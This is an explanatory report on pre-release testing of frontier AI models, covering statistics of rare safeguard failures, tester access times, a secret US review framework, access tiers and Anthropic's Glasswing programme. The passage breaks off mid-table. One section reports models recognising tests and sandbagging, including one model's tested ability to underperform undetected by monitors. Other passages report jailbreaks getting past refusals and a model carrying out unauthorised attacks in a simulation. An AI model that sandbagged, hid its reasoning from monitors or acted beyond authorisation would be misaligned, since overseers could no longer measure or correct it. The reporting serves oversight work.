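Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence of an ability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below about 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time. A series of tests without a failure is much weaker evidence that a safeguard never fails, and even a very rare failure matters when millions of people use a model.

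Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability p each time, and that testers see no failure in n independent trials. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and testers need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. The next table shows how long the trials take when run one after another, for a one-minute conversation and for a task as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

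| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Total time at 1 minute each | Total time at 15.4 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 12 minutes | 8 days |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours | 6 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 days | 5 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 weeks | 53 years |

Testers can run many copies of a model at once, so they can learn a lot about its behavior in short conversations from a test lasting days. Three copies working around the clock would finish 30,000 one-minute trials in a week. Running that many trials is impractical for long tasks. Fitting 30,000 runs of 15.4 hours into the four days that AISI spent on GPT-6.2 Astra would take about 4,800 copies at once and, at $168 a run, about $5 million. A short test of a model that works for hours at a time can find common failures but gives a government almost no information about rare ones.

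OpenAI partly avoids this problem by replaying old ChatGPT conversations. From these replays, it estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. A test of 300 conversations would miss a problem that rare about 97% of the time. When the company checked the method on GPT-5.5, the typical estimate was off by a factor of only 1.2. However, outside testers usually don't have the old conversations that the method requires.

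The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of each other. Trying 300 rewordings of one request is closer to running one trial than 300. Attacks meet neither condition, because attackers search for one prompt that works and then reuse it. A safeguard can pass 30,000 ordinary trials and still fail every time against a particular jailbreak. Developers therefore also pay people and use automated tools to search for jailbreaks, and they keep filters running after release.

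### How much time do outside testers get?

System cards and testers' reports give some access times. Miclchen's Substack post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects them up to April 2026. Miclchen had Claude do the research and spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong. The table combines some of these times with those for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
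|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 18 days from access to final report |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | AISI | 4 days on Zero Energy |

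Testers complain that they now get days instead of weeks, which is hard to check against these figures. The figures cover only disclosed cases and measure slightly different things. SecureBio, for instance, had more time with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-5.5, and AISI may have had Astra for longer than it spent on the range.

SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and METR's testing of GPT-5 both fell short of the recommended time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. SecureBio had 15 business days. METR did its work in three weeks, although it got its first version of the model exactly 20 business days before release.

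Much less is public about rate limits, which cap how many requests a tester can send in a given time. Miclchen's list doesn't include any. This omission matters because a tester who can run only one copy of a model needs three weeks to finish 30,000 short trials, while three copies would finish them in one week.

At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on the Zero Energy range cost roughly $2,000 in model use. That is a small fraction of the cost of five months of specialists' work on the range, which did not stay difficult for long. Building tests that the next model cannot easily pass is probably the expensive part of such testing.

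### Did the public get the model that the testers had?

Developers keep changing a model until launch and afterwards, and a small change can affect test results. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones and a newer one in 6 of 10. With so few runs, two equally good versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed 3 of 10 runs on an industrial range that no model had solved before, so it was probably better.

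Safeguards can change even faster than abilities. SecureBio received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 6, eleven days before release. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cyber requests after AISI had tested a pre-release version. AISI's finding about the model's ability likely still applies to the released version, since tighter filters don't remove a skill, but determining how well those filters work would require a new test.

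A government could deal with much of this by asking the developer to identify the exact version each tester had and list every later change.

### Can models recognise a test?

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. It might avoid a harmful action it would otherwise take, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that future Astra models will always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes course. That is a guess, but it would be risky for a government to assume the opposite.

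Testers look for sandbagging partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected by the company's monitors. The researchers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result shows that it can hide sandbagging, not that it does so by choice. This ability makes small drops in scores hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra's railfree version scored three points lower than GPT-6 Astra's on SecureBio's DNA-screening test. The drop could be due to chance or a real loss of skill, but the score alone can't rule out sandbagging.

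A model's recognising that it is being tested hardly weakens a result like the one on Zero Energy, because although a model can fail on purpose, it can't fake breaking into a network. Recognition is a much bigger problem for tests of behaviour, where a model that had recognised the test would produce a good result anyway.

### Is testing before release just theatre?

Developers decide which outsiders can test a model before release, and those testers often have only days. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale four days after AISI watched it take over a hardened network. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and Anthropic released the model without that assessment.

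Testing has led developers to change models before release, and SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example. In the DNA-screening test, an early version with its filters off refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. The full set of safeguards still blocked every request, so ordinary users would not have noticed the problem, but the model would have refused almost no such requests from anyone who got past the filters. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, all in less than two weeks.

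Developers' own tests have had larger effects. OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals stricter after it noticed that the model resisted jailbreaks less well than before. In September, the company called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety (Young, 2026). OpenAI also says that it tightened security around GPT-6 Astra because of the model's "Critical" cyber abilities. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past GPT-6 Astra's own refusals.

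Outside tests can also show that a model has become worse in one dangerous respect while improving on average, which the developer's summary may not make obvious. At launch, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Twenty-five days after release, on September 28, AISI published results from a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models.

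Testing does find problems and get them fixed, so the charge of theatre is wrong on that point. It is closer to the truth about whether outside testers can stop a launch, since developers can go ahead without their approval. The UK result did lead to a public warning on the day AISI published it, when the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their defences. By then, 18 days had passed since AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and the model had been on sale for two weeks.

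## How does the US government review models before release?

The US government delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 by 13 days in the summer of 2026, although no law required OpenAI to wait. Its authority to review models before release comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. It runs the reviews under a seven-page framework that the White House refuses to publish. Outsiders know the framework only from leaks and a lawsuit, and they know very little about how officials have reviewed any particular model.

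### What is in the executive order?

Section 3 of the order, published on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* page, covers model releases. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates cybersecurity policy.

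The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently fall outside section 3.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

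In the order, the 30-day period of government access comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". News reports, including DW's, often misdescribe it as the last 30 days before public release. If the government gets a model on day 0, trusted partners get it on day 30, and the preview lasts 13 days, as GPT-5.6's did, the public gets it on day 43. Public release on day 30 would leave partners no separate time to use the model defensively.

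Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials access for one afternoon would still comply with the order. The order doesn't cover developers that plan no preview, so it is unclear what the 30 days would precede in their case.

Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, so it does not limit the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls. Section 5 adds that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 50 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue under the order.

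### The 90-day draft

An earlier version would have given the government much more time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a May 20 story, describes a draft under which developers would voluntarily share their models at least 90 days before public release and give some critical infrastructure providers access.

More than a week before he signed the final order, Trump cancelled a stricter version that he said could have hurt American competitiveness. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises the administration, secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. He and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the disclaimer about licensing.

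The draft gave the government at least 90 days with a model before public release, while the signed order gives it up to 30 days before a preview begins. With a 13-day preview, the government gets up to 43 days before public release, a little under half of the draft's 90. The change from "at least" to "up to" probably matters more than the shorter period, because officials no longer have a minimum to cite when a developer is in a hurry.

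### How did the review of GPT-5.6 work?

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on June 24 that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 to trusted partners first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

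The executive order was three weeks old, and the benchmark and framework were not due until August 1, so officials were improvising or, at best, using a draft. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below its own "Critical" level, so either the government's threshold was lower than OpenAI's, or officials wanted to be careful whatever the threshold turned out to be.

Accounts differ on whether the government was only notified of who took part in the preview or could veto individual customers. OpenAI's public statement mentioned only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. But according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

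Government records favour Altman's version. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an official index of messages in which the government told AI labs which trusted partners it had cleared for early access. The earliest message is dated June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began. According to the index, the government drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. So OpenAI probably proposed names and officials approved them. However, the index doesn't name the labs, so the first message could have gone to another company.

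The administration approved the public release on July 8, and OpenAI released the models the next day. It is still unknown what officials tested during those two weeks or what persuaded them to agree. OpenAI wrote at the time that it was working with the administration on the order's framework and "a repeatable process for future model releases".

Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*). A government could test a model for 30 days without choosing the developer's early customers, or choose them without testing the model. The executive order combines the two, and in the case of GPT-5.6 the choice of customers is much better documented than the testing.

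### What is in the secret framework?

The White House announced on August 3 that it had met its deadline for the framework, but would not disclose its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official told Axios that just because something was unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

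On August 4, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies in the meeting agreed to the arrangement. People briefed on the framework then described some of its contents to reporters.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. This wording is broader than the order's cyber benchmark, since it could include biological risks, but also narrower, since it leaves out open-weight models. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the next day that officials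 had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, which stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would make the framework one of the few rules anywhere that limit internal use. A company could then lose a month's work with its best model. But the phrase could refer to government employees, because the order requires protections against insider risk while officials have access. Nobody outside the process can tell which reading is right without the text.

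Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the results more likely to still apply at launch. But it also means officials learn about the model late. If the review reveals a serious flaw, the developer already has a launch date and waiting customers, and has to make any repair in what remains of the 30 days.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to ask for federal records. It sued four agencies on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that the executive order classifies only the benchmarking process and does not mention secrecy for the framework. It also argues that delay would make disclosure worthless, because each new model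 would be reviewed under rules that nobody could examine in time. California legislators, for instance, were about to vote on their own AI standards without seeing the federal ones.

Separately from the court case, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists the progressive consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute among the signatories.

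The Office of Science and Technology Policy responded quickly with 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus published in mid-September. Officials had blacked out almost everything. Marcus (2026) notes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages show little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

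Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government in September. On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, but the office's index shows what the records are.

| Record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security, cyber information-sharing law, privileged discussions |
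| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24, 2026 | 7 | Privileged discussions |
| 28 messages to AI labs clearing trusted partners | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | National security, cyber information-sharing law, confidential business information |

The national security ground is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. That exemption covers only properly classified information, but the official defended withholding "unclassified" material. Officials may have classified the framework later, or classified only part of it. A judge could settle the question, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the documents it had reviewed by early November. The October letter appears to be the latest disclosure as of early December.

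When Protect Democracy asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework, the government offered the draft order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. This thin record isn't suspicious in itself, because a programme that companies are free to ignore needs very little legal authority. It would be a much bigger problem if a court decided that the programme was compulsory in practice.

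### How did the government review later models?

On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launch looks like a shorter version of GPT-5.6's, but Axios attributes the earlier delay to OpenAI's own decision to add safety testing and doesn't mention a government request.

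The government probably treated GPT-6 Astra as covered, since it had restricted a weaker model in June. The clearance messages in the index continue until September 17, two weeks after the launch began, so officials were still approving partners for some model that the public did not yet have and that the index does not identify.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after the last record in the index. It is unclear whether the US government reviewed either of them, or how. A review could have happened without being made public, because the order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

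The US system is difficult to judge from the outside because a model's launch can look the same whether or not officials reviewed it. US officials may have known about AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra and accepted the risk because of OpenAI's safeguards, or they may not have looked at the model at all. Outsiders would see the same launch on the same day in either case, but only the first would show that the review was working.

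### Should US agencies test before the UK does?

In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". A Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), gives a more practical reason: the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

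The companies did not object. Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after the request, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The request may not be the only reason, because *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

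The administration reversed its position within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. After the reversal, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before its November release.

There is a reasonable argument for the US testing first. Each additional organisation that holds a model without its safeguards is another place it could be stolen from, and a government will naturally want to repair its own networks before others learn how to break into them. But testing in a fixed order leaves less time for whoever goes second. If a model's release interval is 45 days and the US takes its full 30, British testers have 15 days at most, and less if the developer is slow to give notice. Making the better-funded UK institute wait could also delay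 the most informative tests. Simultaneous testing would avoid these delays but somewhat increase the risk of theft.

It is also unclear whether the secret framework itself restricts sharing with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raised in *The Many Open Questions* two days after the reversal. Developers and allies have little to plan around when the administration can make an informal request in September and drop it in October.

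### Is the voluntary review really a licence?

Critics call the system de facto licensing because the review is voluntary in law but developers can't refuse it in practice. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. Much of its case depends on timing. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, giving the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. OpenAI told its staff about the government's request 12 days later. It would have had good reason to agree after seeing what had just happened to its closest competitor.

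The administration's political opponents are not the only critics. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach and also used the phrase "de facto licensing regime". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source familiar with the discussions who said the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

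The administration can correctly say that the order disclaims licensing and that officials never ordered OpenAI to do anything. Legally, the export controls don't contradict section 3(c) either, because Commerce acted under a different authority. But the disclaimer gives developers little protection, because officials who can't create a licence under section 3 can still punish an unwelcome release by other means.

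If a developer declined a request, launched anyway and suffered no consequences, the word "voluntary" would be accurate. No such case is known among the major American developers. The evidence consists of one forceful use of export controls and one request that a company disliked but accepted. These make it plausible that officials made a threat, but don't prove that they did.

A licensing law usually has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Under Executive Order 14409, the benchmark is classified, the framework is secret and the 30-day period is unenforceable. A developer that cooperates therefore takes on many of the burdens of a licence without the usual protections.

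The lack of rules also makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other, and argues that the public might never find out. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Several bills in Congress would replace the arrangement with a statutory one.

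### Who checks the NSA's decision?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside this small group has both the expertise and the access to notice. The criticism slightly overstates the director's role, because under the order the NSA shares the work on the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA. But the NSA has by far the most relevant expertise of the three, and its director decides which models are covered, so the practical worry seems right.

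A threshold that is too low would delay harmless models, and one that is too high would let a dangerous model through without review. PBS reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who otherwise welcomed the order as a step in the right direction, was also concerned that it is vague about how the NSA chooses models.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. They already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add some time and cost to a review limited to 30 days. The centres also depend on the government, and several depend on the Department of War in particular. They could catch technical errors in the benchmark, but they would find it hard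 to object if the department's leaders wanted a particular answer.

Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of one of the bills, would go further and move the work to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency could publish more of its reasoning, but it would still need the NSA's help to judge whether a model can break into well-defended networks. Much of the evidence for that judgment would probably stay classified.

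### Does secrecy favour the largest companies?

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that companies that have read the framework can design their testing and launch plans around it, while others have to guess. Stan also notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its August briefing. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, firms that officials had not briefed might decide against a review because they knew too little about it.

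Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs also worry that if some closed models pass a federal review, a bank or hospital may treat those models as "government-approved" and avoid all others, including models that officials never invited to take part. Open models could then lose customers even if the government never criticized them.

However, the review also burdens large developers, because the government delays their launches while a company slightly behind the frontier can release whenever it likes. In June, OpenAI lost 13 days of public sales of its best model. The order also lets any developer ask whether a model in development is covered, so a small lab does not depend entirely on an invitation. The disadvantage is probably largest for a company that is about to build its first covered model and learns the rules only when it asks, perhaps after it has promised customers a release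 date.

### The case for a fast, private and voluntary review

The administration presents the arrangement as a limited partnership. After the signing, the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and warned that oversight on that scale would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts the arrangement with what it calls Biden's top-down approach and describes the goal as getting "the best and safest tech" into use quickly. It also rejects the charge of favouritism, saying the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

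The strongest evidence for this view is how quickly the White House could act informally. Congress had not passed a licensing law by the summer of 2026, and a new statutory agency would have needed months or years to hire staff and write rules. The White House got a restricted launch of GPT-5.6 within days of asking for one. Informality let it both make and correct mistakes quickly. It dropped its policy on British testing within weeks, which would have been much harder if the policy had been part of a regulation.

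Voluntary cooperation also gives officials help they might struggle to compel, such as a developer's advice on how to get the best performance from its model. A company is more likely to come forward early if it expects a fair and confidential hearing, whereas the prospect of punishment gives it a reason to understate what its model can do. This argument depends on companies trusting the government, and the export controls on Anthropic's models probably weakened that trust.

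The government argues for secrecy on the grounds that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This argument is most convincing for the benchmark, because foreign intelligence services would learn from a published test what the NSA considers difficult, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is fairly convincing for the partner lists, which name companies' confidential customers and which an attacker could use to decide whom to target for early access to a powerful model.

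The case for secrecy is much weaker for the review procedures. Companies need to know how long a review lasts, which version to submit, who may use the model during the review, and how to contest a decision. None of this would obviously help an attacker. Officials have already described the framework to a group of competitors, and much of its reported content appeared in the press the same day. Even so, according to the October letter, the government cannot reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

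## Who should get access first?

Most of the 60 pages that the US government is withholding are messages about which organisations could use a new model before the public. Organisations with early access can repair their software while attackers still lack the model. They also get a valuable product before their competitors do, so the choice is partly about security and partly about business. Developers have made most of these choices, but the US government has taken a larger part since June 2026.

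### How do access tiers work?

The provider of a hosted model can control who uses it, which of its abilities each customer gets, how much they can use it, and how they must prove their identity. It can tighten or loosen each of these controls by degrees and choose different settings for different models.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives vetted users more help with security work, has two tiers above standard access. In Daybreak Blue, some models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as authorised security assessments, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The table shows some of the settings OpenAI lists on its help page.

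| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any user of the model | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations only |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

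Even after approval, the extra help stays off until someone turns it on. Customers can use it only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't resell it or build it into a product for their own customers. An organisation that gets GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from internet addresses on an approved list.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Cyber Verification Program. At first, approved organisations faced fewer blocks when using Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The programme now also covers the more capable Mythos models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organisations can use that model, while the public uses its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2.

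### What do identity checks cost ordinary users?

An independent researcher who wants access to Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. The researcher must also pass an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The programme excludes anyone under 18 and isn't available in every region.

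Mistakes can be hard to correct. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI apologises for a verification fault that led it to remove some Blue users' access. It asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. If someone fails the identity check, support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it.

The physical security key makes it much harder for an attacker to take over a vetted researcher's account and get the same reduced refusals as the researcher. It does not stop a vetted person who means harm. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", so the company still has to monitor what approved users do.

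Organisations go through a separate process, often with help from an OpenAI account team. The burden is therefore heaviest for people who work alone, some of whom find important flaws. People who don't want to hand over an ID can still use the standard model, but it may refuse legitimate security work. Giving rejected applicants a reason and a second review would probably remove much of the unfairness with little loss of security.

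### Why did Anthropic withhold Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected partners access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

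Anthropic wanted safeguards that could block Claude Mythos's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones on a less capable model first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) supported limiting access to security researchers because it would give the software industry time to prepare.

Eleven launch partners joined Anthropic: seven technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the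 free credits ran out, it planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, so an organisation that passes the vetting can now buy about three times as much use for the same money.

The choice of partners was sensible if the aim was to protect as many people as possible through a small group, because a single fix by Microsoft or Apple can reach hundreds of millions of devices. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, acknowledges that the first group did not represent power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware well. The company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries that day. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports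 that the company declined to name them. Withholding the names keeps a list of attractive targets from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the choices were fair.

All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model in April, but that is different from using it to repair a country's software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access by the June expansion, eight weeks after the launch. ENISA mostly advises and coordinates, so its access helps a European hospital or power company only if the agency can pass on what it learns.

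Confidentiality agreements at first made it difficult for Glasswing partners to share what they found. Anthropic later let them publish their findings, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported in May. Organisations without the model can benefit a lot from this because they mainly need the fixes.

Foreign partners also depend on decisions in Washington. On June 12, ten days after the expansion, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 for every Glasswing partner, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. The US export controls on Anthropic's models came the same day. An allied government that plans its cyber defence around an American model therefore needs a second option. In October, Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved Glasswing members into one of them, "Specialized Access".

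### What did Glasswing's partners find and fix?

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

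The 10,000 figure is the number of flaws found, and the update doesn't include how many of them were fixed. It includes figures for a separate project in which Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs. Anyone can read the code of these programs, and volunteers often maintain them.

| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity, May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
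| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The checks suggest that most of the flaws the model reports are real, but that it often overstates their severity. Maintainers asked to see some of the 530 reports before anyone had checked them.

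Maintainers had patched only 14% of the reported flaws. The figure is low partly because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic probably missed some unannounced repairs. But several maintainers also told the company that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic puts the average repair time at two weeks, which is too low if it covers only flaws already fixed, because that leaves out the slowest repairs.

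Companies that repair their own code can move much faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. These flaws may have been less serious, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs limits open-source security more than a shortage of powerful models does.

Otto (2026) reports in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* that some open-source maintainers were still so overwhelmed in October that they had stopped accepting AI-generated security reports. In August, Anthropic had announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, with patching as one of three priorities. Credits pay for a model's work, but a maintainer still has to decide whether each proposed repair is safe to accept.

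### How much is a head start worth?

The case for giving defenders a model first is that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them. How well this works depends on how fast they can make repairs.

Suppose that a model finds 1,000 flaws and that defenders fix 20 a day. These figures are invented. The work takes 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 days. If the public gets the model after 30 days, without safeguards that stop attackers from using it, the number of flaws still open is

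1,000 − (20 × 30) = 400.

The next table changes one invented assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Flaws open when attackers get the ability |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
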